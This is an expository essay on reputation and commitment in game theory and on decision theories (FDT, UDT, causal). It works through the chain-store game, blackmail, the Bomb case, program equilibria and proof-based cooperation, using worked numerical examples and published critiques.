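The 1982 results describe particular equilibria of particular games. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a much more general result. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once, move at the same time as he does, and have seen all earlier play. If the opponents give any positive probability to his being a player who always performs the single act he would most like to commit to, then his payoff in every Nash equilibrium has a lower bound. As his discount factor approaches 1, this bound approaches the payoff he would get by committing to that act.

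The proof counts how often he can surprise his opponents. The chain store has sequential moves, but the argument works there too. Suppose that p starts at 1/10 and the incumbent fights everyone who enters. A rival enters only if she thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/2. A committed incumbent was certain to fight, so by Bayes' rule the sight of a fight at least doubles the probability that he is committed. After one entry it is at least 1/5, after two at least 2/5, and after three at least 4/5. From then on a fight is more likely than not, and nobody enters. So he will never have to fight more than three times. In general, the number of fights is at most

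log(1/p) / log 2

rounded down, which is three for a prior of 1/10 and nine for 1/1,000.

In a game without end, the worst case for an incumbent who always fights is that the three entrants come first, which gives him 0 in the first three towns and 5 in every later one. With discount factor δ, this is worth as much as a steady payoff of 5δ³ per town, or about 3.6 if δ is 0.9 and 4.85 if it is 0.99. An ordinary incumbent can always choose to fight everyone, so no equilibrium can give him less. If entrants had no doubt about his type, accommodating every entrant for 2 each time would also be an equilibrium, but their doubt rules it out if he is patient.

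The rivals may also suspect that he follows some other rule. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, emphasise that the bound depends only on the probability the rivals give to the one committed type. It stays the same even if they give a large probability to some very different, crazy type.

The guarantee covers his payoff but not his conduct. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, studied how often a patient player with this kind of reputation performs the act he would have committed to. In their version of the entry game, the incumbent sets his price at the same time as the rival decides, so a low price costs him something even if she stays out. Let c be that cost as a share of his profit from an unchallenged market, and let γ be the chance of a low price above which rivals prefer to stay out. He may then fight in as little as

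(1 − c)γ / (1 − cγ)

of the rounds. Suppose c is 0.2 and γ is 0.5. By always fighting he would get 0.8 a round. He can get the same average by fighting in only half of the rounds in which rivals stay out, for an average of 0.9 in those rounds, and accommodating an entrant for 0 in one round out of nine. He then fights in 4/9 of all rounds, or 44%. Li and Pei prove that if he is patient enough, some equilibrium comes as close as one likes to any frequency between this minimum and 100%.

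Their formula also has an odd consequence for policy. If a government subsidised entry so that rivals stayed out only when a low price was at least 90% likely, the incumbent would have to fight in at least 88% of rounds. If the subsidy were large enough to make entry profitable even against low prices, he would stop fighting.

### Where a record falls short

Opponents can easily recognize a policy of fighting every entrant, but many of the best commitments are to act with certain probabilities, which opponents can only estimate from past play. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) shows that outside zero-sum games such a commitment is fragile. The leader's ideal probabilities make the follower only just willing to respond as the leader wants, so even a small error in the follower's estimate can change the response.

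The earlier game with Top and Bottom illustrates this. The leader's ideal commitment is to play Bottom half the time, which earns him 5/8 if the follower plays Right. Suppose she has seen an odd number of rounds and trusts the frequencies in them. Half the time she has seen more Tops than Bottoms and plays Left, which gives him only 1/8. His average is then 3/8, less than the 1/2 he could get by always playing Bottom. He can do better by leaving a margin for error. If she has seen 25 rounds and he plays Bottom 70% of the time, she plays Right about 98% of the time and he averages about 0.57. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the payoff from such adjusted commitments approaches the leader's full payoff as the number of observations grows. The follower in their model never doubts that the leader is committed, so even a player who is bound to his policy has this difficulty if others can learn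 the policy only from his acts.

Opponents may also see past acts unclearly. Mailath and Samuelson consider a firm that chooses high or low effort and sells to a new customer each round. The firm gets 2 a round if it always chooses high effort and customers respond by buying a customised product. It gets 1 if it chooses low effort and they buy a standard one. As in the chain store game, customers need to think high effort is at least 50% likely before they buy the customised product. Suppose they see only a signal of past effort that is right two-thirds of the time. A good signal may come from a firm that made low effort, so it raises their confidence much less than seeing the effort itself would. With a prior of 1/10, the bound on the expected number of rounds in which they might respond wrongly rises from three to about 40.

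A sufficiently patient firm can still wait this out and get a payoff close to 2. It needs its reputation more than it would if customers saw everything, because with this much noise and no chance that the firm is a committed type, the only equilibrium outcome is low effort in every round, however patient the firm is.

But a reputation built on noisy evidence doesn't last. Mailath and Samuelson describe their proof with Martin Cripps that customers in this situation eventually learn whether the firm is committed. Once customers trust an ordinary firm, it is tempted to cut its effort now and then, because a bad signal could be bad luck. Over a long enough period, though, customers can tell from the frequency of bad signals that the firm isn't committed. This doesn't contradict the bound on a patient firm's payoff, because the firm calculates that payoff from the start, and it may depend little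 on the distant future.

In some games a player never gets the chance to build a record. Levine and Fudenberg warned that their result needs modifying when one side moves first. In one of their examples, which Mailath and Samuelson retell, a customer decides whether to buy before the firm chooses its effort. If she buys, high effort gives each of them 1, while with low effort the firm gets 2 and the customer loses 1. If she doesn't buy, both get 0. Even if customers think there is a small chance that the firm is committed to high effort, there is an equilibrium in which the firm gets 0 forever, because nobody ever buys and so it can't show what it would have done. The chain store doesn't have this problem, because a rival who doubts the incumbent enters, which gives him a chance to prove her wrong. Gauthier's early farmer is in the firm's position, since he can't return help that his neighbour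 never gives.

A rival who returns each round creates a different difficulty. A rival who plays once enters only if entry is profitable in that round, but a returning rival may accept a fight now, hoping that the incumbent will give up later. Kreps and Wilson find that if only the incumbent's payoffs are in doubt, a single rival with 20 chances to enter behaves just like 20 separate rivals. That changes if the incumbent also thinks the rival might be a type who gains from entering even when the incumbent fights. Both then have a reputation to protect, and an ordinary incumbent and an ordinary rival may fight for many rounds, each with a small chance of giving in at any point. The first to give in is revealed as ordinary and loses most of the gains still available. Counting surprises doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the rival will come to expect a fight, and she may enter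 anyway.

### What only a policy can supply

The chain store game weakens the case for updateless decision theory in repeated dealings. If entrants see a 1/10 chance that the incumbent is a committed fighter, an incumbent who decides case by case gets 91 points out of 100 without doing anything that looks bad to him at the time. His early threats are credible because carrying them out would protect his later income. Keeping a good record also gave a case-by-case agent a reason to pay in repeated counterfactual mugging.

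The incumbent profits from his rivals' belief that he might be committed to fighting, whether or not he is. Suppose an incumbent in the same 20 towns is bound to fight but can't prove it. Rivals treat him exactly as they treat the ordinary incumbent who imitates commitment, so the first 17 stay out. In the last three towns he fights everyone who enters, and earns a combined average of about 4.4, compared with the ordinary incumbent's 6. His total is therefore about 89.4, less than the ordinary incumbent's 91.

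An updateless incumbent wouldn't have to be so rigid. If the rivals respond only to his record, his choice of policy affects them only through his acts. He then maximizes expected utility by behaving as the ordinary incumbent does, and he also gets 91. He does better only if the rivals can predict what he would do in situations they haven't seen. In that case he adopts a policy of fighting any rival who enters, all 20 stay out, and he gets 100. The extra 9 points all come from the last three towns.

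The difference is larger if the rivals know which kind of incumbent they face. An incumbent known to decide case by case gets 40, while an updateless one whose policy they can predict still gets 100. A case-by-case incumbent's reputation depends on the possibility that some players in his position would fight regardless. Those players needn't be updateless, since they might simply like fighting, but if everyone knew that none existed, he couldn't build a reputation by imitating them.

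An updateless incumbent also has an advantage when later opponents can't see what happened. Suppose a price war in one town would stay secret from the rivals in all the others. Fighting there can't improve the incumbent's reputation, so a case-by-case incumbent would accommodate. The rival in that town can work this out, so she enters and he gets 2. If she could predict that he would fight even in secret, she would stay out and he would get 5. The payoffs are the same in a single encounter with a stranger, and in the last town when the rivals know that he is ordinary.

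In all these cases, the updateless incumbent depends on rivals predicting his policy without a record of his behavior. Suppose a rival predicts it with probability r and otherwise enters. A policy of fighting then earns the incumbent 5r on average and accommodating earns 2, so fighting is the better policy only if r is above 0.4. In the early towns of a long series, rivals could have learned to expect a fight by watching him, but in a last, secret or single encounter they have to predict it without that evidence.

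## Blackmail and the bomb: keeping to a policy that has already failed

People who have to predict a policy without a record will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose an updateless incumbent has a policy of fighting, and the rival in the last town misjudges him and opens a shop. The policy has already failed to keep her out, and fighting her will cost him 2 and deter nobody. He fights anyway, because a policy of fighting looked best before she made her mistake.

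Blackmail raises the same problem at higher stakes. A policy of refusing to pay can discourage blackmailers, but the victim only has to follow it after receiving a threat.

### When refusing is the better policy

Suppose a blackmailer has information whose publication would cost her victim L = $100,000, and she demands d = $10,000 to keep quiet. Threats are risky for her, so she makes one only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If he refuses, she publishes the information. Neither will ever be in such a position again, so he has no reputation like the chain store's to protect.

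Let q be the probability that she predicts correctly, both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse. Someone who would pay receives a threat with probability q and loses d. Someone who would refuse receives one only if she makes a mistake, but then loses L. Refusing is the better policy if

(1 − q)L < qd

or if q is above L/(L + d), which is about 0.91 here. If her accuracy is 95%, the two policies compare as follows.

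| Policy | Chance of a threat | Loss after a threat | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 95% | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| Refuse | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 |

Judged before any threat arrives, refusing is better by an average of $4,500, but once the threat has been made, it is worse by $90,000. An agent that decides case by case therefore pays, and a blackmailer who foresees this will threaten it. An updateless agent refuses, even in the one case in twenty where the blackmailer wrongly expected it to pay.

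An updateless agent still pays in some cases. If a blackmailer threatens payers with probability h and refusers with probability f, refusing is better only when f/h is below d/L. In this example, that means she must be more than ten times as likely to threaten a payer as a refuser. If she threatens everyone she has information about, without trying to predict whether they will pay, the updateless agent pays too.

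### Functional decision theory

Much of the debate about such cases concerns functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. A causal agent considers what would happen if it performed a different act, while an FDT agent considers what would happen if the mathematical function it uses to decide gave a different output.

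The two questions have different answers when something else computes the same function. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the sum. Similarly, an agent and a predictor's accurate model of it compute the same decision, so when an FDT agent imagines deciding differently, it also imagines a different prediction. It doesn't do this for coincidental matches. If both calculators are pink, imagining one green gives no reason to imagine the other green.

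Yudkowsky and Soares use a blackmail problem to distinguish FDT from evidential theory. A householder has heard a rumour that termites will do $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is then proof that there are no termites. But payers have termites just as often as refusers do. If one house in ten is infested, payers lose an extra $900 on average. Causal and FDT agents both refuse, because the termites don't depend on the decision under either theory.

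Causal and functional theory disagree about ordinary blackmail because they treat observations differently. In simplified notation, each agent chooses the act a that maximises one of these quantities:

causal: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

functional: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

Here V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, F is its decision function, and "do" marks what the agent hypothetically changes. A causal agent keeps x fixed as a fact about the world, while an FDT agent uses x only to determine which output of F to vary. So even after receiving a threat, an FDT agent can imagine refusing and conclude that it probably would not have been threatened.

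In their example, the blackmailer has written a program that will publish the information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each side, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she is confident that he will pay. Suppose she always threatens payers and mistakenly threatens refusers 0.09% of the time. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs an average of $900, so an FDT agent refuses even when it knows that she has made a mistake. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and the agent would pay. (The paper prints this second rate as 0.011%, evidently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

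FDT is very close to UDT, but the equation in the FDT paper varies the output for one observation at a time, as Dai's first algorithm did. Dai's revised theory compares whole policies. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, and that the choice affects some multi-agent problems but none of those in the paper. They also assume that the agent starts with a graph of what depends on its decision function, whereas Dai left this to the agent's mathematical intuition. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a common reading of FDT does worse than an updateless theory when the coin in counterfactual mugging is deterministic.

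### Once the threat has arrived

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay her $1. She is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse to pay may seldom receive such threats, but you have already received one and can no longer choose to avoid it.

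FDT would often recommend paying the dollar. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. But Schwarz can stipulate that she is as accurate as he likes, and then FDT recommends ruin over the loss of a dollar.

Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdict from premises both sides accept. Yudkowsky and Soares have some reason to distrust intuitions here, because people's intuitions about similar problems conflict. They discuss Derek Parfit's case of a man dying in the desert, whom a driver will take to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Many people think he should pay once he is safe. Many also think one should take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, although both problems ask a person to give up $1,000 after a predictor has given him something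 worth $1,000,000.

The comparison with the hitchhiker doesn't quite fit the blackmail victim. The hitchhiker's willingness to pay saved his life, so he is paying for something he received, whereas the victim's willingness to refuse failed to prevent the threat.

One defender, whom a reader quoted to Schwarz, argued that a person facing the threat can't assume he is the real victim. He might be a hypothetical victim whose response the blackmailer is considering, and his decision helps determine which he is. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. His answer seems right for a human blackmailer, who can predict how someone would respond without creating a second person who faces the threat. It is less obviously right for a predictor that runs a detailed simulation.

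Schwarz also argues that a causal agent can get the same protection by having different preferences. Someone with enough pride would rather see the information published than give in. In the $10,000 example, the humiliation of paying would have to be as bad for him as losing another $90,000. He then refuses because he wants to, and a blackmailer who knows him leaves him alone. Similarly, two prisoners who care about each other's sentences as much as their own will both stay silent. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have produced such motives, and says that for a world like ours he would build a causal agent that cares about others.

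Pride is a cruder protection than a policy, though. A proud man also refuses a blackmailer who threatens everyone, and loses $100,000 where an updateless agent would lose $10,000. But he never has to do something he would rather not do.

### If the function had given another output

An FDT agent that refuses has to consider what would have happened if its decision function had returned "pay". What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call such a supposition counterpossible because it could not have been true.

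Schwarz doubts that anyone knows how to reason from an impossible supposition. Mathematicians often assume something false in order to refute it, but anything follows from a contradiction, so by their rules the agent could conclude both that the threat would come if it paid and that it wouldn't. The agent also presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which rules out what it is supposing, so its probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. And if it supposes that FDT recommends a different act in this problem, it is unclear whether it can hold fixed what FDT recommends in others. If it can't, it might choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

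Will MacAskill raises a related problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer and leaves it off every negative one. The calculator gives the negative of each sum if people there use the sign as we do, but does ordinary arithmetic if they use it the other way round. MacAskill thinks the only difference is how people interpret the display. If he is right, there is no fact about whether a predictor is running the same algorithm as an agent, and so no fact about what FDT recommends.

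Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, and say that working out what depends on a decision function is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They note that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may well be true. Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories who commented on MacAskill's critique, adds that causal decision theory also has to take the causal structure of a problem as given. He thinks anyone who explains minds as computations already needs facts about which computation a system is running. These replies show that other theories face similar difficulties, but they don't provide a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning.

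The calculation about blackmail doesn't need counterpossibles, because it compares people who would pay with people who would refuse, and both kinds can exist. Schwarz himself asks why FDT doesn't have the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, which could be true. Demski points out that UDT is well defined for any problem that can be drawn as a tree of chance events and choices by a single agent, because each policy then has a definite expected utility. The difficulty with counterpossibles is therefore a better objection to FDT's general method than to the policy of refusing blackmail.

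### A father who followed the same theory

An FDT agent imagines a change in what FDT recommends, so its choice can seem to affect people who never tried to predict it. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born.

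Suppose that a childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life with children 1, and not existing 0. Let s be the probability that his father followed FDT, and assume that a father who didn't follow FDT would have had children anyway. If FDT recommends having children, the man exists and gets 1. If it recommends against, his expected utility is 10(1 − s). When s is above 0.9, he therefore has children and gets 1. A causal agent in his place takes his existence as given, so he has no children and gets 10.

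A disposition to refuse blackmail usually prevents threats, but no one rewards this man for his disposition. A commenter objected that if all his ancestors had reasoned this way, nothing would explain how the family began. Schwarz replied that he meant only that the father probably followed FDT. He added that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in such cases.

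### The bomb

MacAskill designed his own example to make following the best policy look as bad as possible. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. An agent that follows FDT takes Left and burns to death.

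The arithmetic is the same as for blackmail, with $100 as the demand. An agent whose policy is to take Right when it sees a bomb almost always pays $100. An agent whose policy is to take Left almost always finds no bomb and pays nothing. If burning to death is as bad as losing B dollars, Left is the better policy when

B/10²⁴ < 100

or when B is less than 10²⁶. An agent that would accept no risk of such a death, however small, to save $100 would take Right under FDT too. But most people accept far greater risks for less.

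MacAskill thinks a decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that knows exactly what each of its acts will lead to should choose the one with the best result. In the bomb case, the agent knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100. FDT recommends Left, so it violates the principle.

Demski replied that an agent should judge its policy by the prior, which favours Left by a trillion trillion to one. To him, objecting to the policy because of the bomb is like objecting to a good bet because it lost. He also thinks that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and by Bomb's own description, an agent with a policy of taking Left would almost never face it. The comparison with gambling is imperfect, however, because this agent can still take the other box, whereas a gambler who has lost can't withdraw his bet.

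*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* similarly defends FDT by arguing that critics overlook the stipulated dependence between agent and predictor in these stories. MacAskill can accept that dependence and still object, because his agent can see that this is the rare case in which the prediction was wrong.

Demski's standard allows an agent to act on what it learns. MacAskill suggested that it didn't, with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but found after tasting both that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the best policy under her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer, so she should choose hummus. The best policy here amounts to ordinary updating, as it does with Dai's urn, but not in Bomb, because there what the agent would do on seeing a bomb affects whether there is one.

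That depends on a detail MacAskill left open, as another commenter pointed out. If the predictor showed the simulated agent an empty Left box, her prediction didn't depend on what the agent does when it sees a bomb, so an updateless agent that sees one would take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* avoids the ambiguity by specifying that she predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

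If the simulation did see a bomb, an agent looking at a bomb can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. Suppose the agent cares only about what happens to itself, whichever one it is. Taking Right saves its life if it is real, and it loses nothing by doing so if it is simulated. The commenter noted that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole world histories rather than to an individual's place in them. He thought this might be a problem for applying UDT to people, but not for designing an AI system, which need not be selfish in this way.

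### Commitment without a claim of rationality

Causal theorists and defenders of FDT agree that someone who expects to meet a good enough blackmailer should bind himself to refuse if he can. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* builds on this agreement. It proposes that a person resolve, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to bind himself to do beforehand, much as in Meacham's cohesive theory. In practice he will then act like an FDT agent. If he sees a bomb in the Left box, he still takes Left for the sake of his past self, though he may well think the choice irrational.

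This separates the claim that such a commitment is useful from the claim that burning to death can be rational. The essay presents this as the most that people with conventional views are likely to accept, though its author prefers the stronger view.

As with Nesov's contract, a causal agent gains nothing by committing after a prediction has been made, so it would adopt a narrower commitment that covers only future predictions. This is an objection to the essay's claim that the commitment is good by definition. The essay's answer is that the difference hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted them closely enough to tell the two commitments apart.

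A commenter on the essay saw an advantage in the narrower commitment. A person can't commit to anything before he exists, so under this rule he wouldn't have to act as if he were securing his own existence. That removes the problem in Procreation, but the rule is no longer fully updateless.

MacAskill suggests that causal theory can already explain why such dispositions are valuable. Under what he calls Global CDT, one judges acts, characters and rules separately by their causal effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though the right character to have is a cooperative one. Another comment on the *Reframing* essay, apparently by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, similarly distinguishes the rational act from the rational way of deciding. On this view, Newcomb's problem shows that the two can conflict, just as an act that does the most good can break a rule that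 does the most good. The distinction describes the blackmail victim's position well, but he still has to decide whether to pay.

### Which results count

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents usually end up better off. Against the blackmailer whose predictions are 95% accurate, refusers lose less than payers on average. But among people who receive a threat, refusers lose ten times as much as payers.

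Schwarz prefers the second comparison. In his view, a theory should do well across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He agrees that a selfish person might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, but doesn't think this makes its recommendations correct. He also concedes that he can't prove his measure is the right one. MacAskill adds that lifetime results depend on the environment. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, a parent would hope her child followed some other theory.

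Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a fair comparison includes only problems in which the outcome depends on what the agent does there, not on which theory it uses. They had found no fair problem in which FDT did worse than a rival, but they acknowledge that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game could punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. The payoff would depend only on acts, yet an FDT agent couldn't avoid the punishment. They suggest comparing its result with that of a causal agent playing against a copy of itself, but they have no general method for finding the right comparison.

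Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, evaluates a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policymaker could make everyone in a population follow it. He proposes personal decision theory (PDT), under which each person chooses the act with the best expected result for himself. Under Sjölander's version of causal theory, each person instead chooses the act that would be best on average if everyone performed it. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest. Everyone smokes under his causal theory, including the 40% it is bad for, whereas only the people it is good for smoke under PDT.

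Sjölander proves that no theory does better than PDT by this measure, given two assumptions. Agents must have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to maximise, which for PDT means that each person knows exactly what utility every act would bring him. The theory a person follows must also affect his utility only through the act he performs. If U(a, d) is his utility when he performs act a and follows theory d, this means that

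U(a, d) = U(a)

Given both assumptions, the result is not surprising, because nobody can do better than take the action he correctly believes is best for him.

The second assumption fails in the cases under dispute. A blackmailer who can tell how someone makes decisions may threaten him, or leave him alone, before he has done anything. Sjölander says the same about Newcomb's problem if the agent's decision theory influences the prediction, so his theorem doesn't apply there. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which switching everyone from evidential to causal theory raises the chance of a prediction that they will take both boxes. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box, causal agents gain x and lose an average of zΔ. They do better only if

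Δ < x/z

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the switch must therefore raise that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. By Sjölander's measure, refusing is also the better policy against a sufficiently accurate blackmailer. Schwarz would reply that he is asking what a victim should do, not which theory a policymaker should promote.

### How the predictor works

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026), a statistician at the University of Toronto, defends causal theory by asking how a predictor could make its predictions. Neal first considers methods that are possible today. A predictor could examine people, look at their school grades or place of birth, and use statistical patterns to do somewhat better than chance. Evidential theory recommends taking one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Neal argues that once the method is spelled out, taking both boxes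 is clearly rational.

FDT may give the same advice. MacAskill considered a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. This predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes. MacAskill thought this undermined FDT, because the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory. Demski replied that it isn't clear one should take only one box against such a weak predictor.

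Neal thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. If a mind depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. Someone facing the boxes might therefore be the simulation, and his choice might cause the predictor to fill the real person's box. If he thinks there is an even chance of this and cares how much the real person wins, taking one box adds an expected $500,000, while taking both adds $500. Causal theory then recommends taking one box, without any counterpossible reasoning.

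In Bomb, this kind of causal reasoning supports two different answers, depending on what the agent expects to do. Suppose that the simulation sees a bomb, and that the agent cares about the real person even if it is only the simulation. If the agent expects to take Right, the simulation and the real person will both see a bomb, so it can give itself an even chance of being either. It then takes Right, because taking Left would carry an even chance of burning to death. If the agent expects to take Left, the real person will almost never see a bomb, so an agent that sees one is almost certainly the simulation and can save the real person $100 by taking Left.

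Each choice is reasonable for an agent that expects to make it, just as asking for $10 and asking for $20 could both be stable in the coin-flip game. A causal agent that expects to take Right therefore has no reason to change its mind. An updateless agent compares the two policies from the start and chooses Left if it values its life at less than 10²⁶ dollars.

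## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma between players who predict each other

In blackmail and in Bomb, only one side predicts the other. The simplest case in which both players can predict each other is a single prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of one program. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

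Unlike Dai's numbered copies, these two receive the same input, so they return the same output. An updateless player compares the program's two possible policies. Each copy gets 3 if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the player cooperates. A causal player takes the other copy's act as given, so it defects, as it would in any one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and both copies get 1. The causal player can predict this outcome, but if it is sure that the other copy will defect, cooperating would only reduce its own payoff from 1 to 0.

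Schwarz notes that FDT also recommends cooperating, because both copies compute the same function. He sides with the causal player, arguing in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that neither player can bring about mutual cooperation alone. The dispute is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy in the predictor's role. But here the causal player can't object that someone is rewarding irrationality, because the payoffs depend only on what the two players do.

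The resemblance doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then earns 3r on average and defecting earns r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r, so cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

### Programs that read each other

Players rarely meet copies of themselves, but they can create a similar dependence between their acts by letting programs play for them. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then outputs an act. In a 2004 paper, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

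His solution to the prisoner's dilemma is a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this program CliqueBot. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1.

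A causal player has the same reason to submit CliqueBot as an updateless one, because the other program reads the submission, and so the submission causes that program's act. The recommendations of causal and updateless decision theory therefore differ much less when players can read each other's code than when they are copies of each other.

CliqueBot works because it is a conditional commitment, one that depends on the other player's commitment or program. Committing to a single act would not help, since the other player's best response is to defect whichever act it is. A player can deter defection only with a commitment that changes his own act when the other's commitment changes.

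But commitments of this kind can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma if one player commits to matching the other's act and the other commits to doing the opposite. If both commit to matching, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their commitments don't determine which.

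Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment respond to the other player's commitment instead of the act that results from it. In their example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer or act alone. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, which counts as defecting, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. A spouse who acts alone cooperates or defects, and the other side's lawyer can't tell in advance which. With the usual payoffs, a spouse gets the following.

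| Spouse's choice | Against a flexible lawyer | Against a tough lawyer | Against a spouse who cooperates alone | Against a spouse who defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Hire a tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate alone | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect alone | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and it is strictly better if the other spouse also hires one. So both spouses can hire flexible lawyers and each get a payoff of 3 in a game they play only once.

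Their general result is the commitment folk theorem. For any two-player game with finitely many acts, there is a set of commitment devices whose equilibria yield every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the other could hold her to. The devices are voluntary: each player can still choose an act in the ordinary way, and the other player's device cannot respond to that choice. The payoffs are those the ordinary folk theorem allows in repeated games, but the players reach them in a single round.

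Some of these payoffs require the players to divide good and bad outcomes between them. In another of the paper's examples, two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and 0 each if both give way, while a player who fights alone gets 10 and leaves the other with 0. In a repeated game they could take turns fighting alone and average 5 each. In a single round they need a lottery that neither can rig. To hold one, each player can attach a secretly chosen 0 or 1 to her device. The first player fights alone if the numbers match, and the second does if they differ. If one player picks her number at random, the other can't change the odds. If a player submits a different device, her opponent fights and she gets at most 2.

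The theorem doesn't imply that players will cooperate. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma with devices. So is a lottery that gives one player 13/3 on average and the other only 1, the same division that a leader could approach in a long repeated game. Players have to agree somehow on which devices to use.

### Cooperation by proof

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. If two programmers write versions that differ only in a comment or the name of a variable, the programs defect against each other. According to *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes criticize the devices in the general theorem for a similar weakness, which is that they cooperate only with the exact devices in the planned equilibrium.

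One repair is to have programs look for proofs about each other's behaviour. A program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to k symbols long for one that shows its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot, however that program is written, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that will defect.

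The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the copies cooperate if k is large enough. Their proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is roughly that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

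Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If P has a short enough proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, P then has a proof within the limit, so both copies find it and cooperate. This is also a program equilibrium, since no other program can exploit DupocBot to get more than 3.

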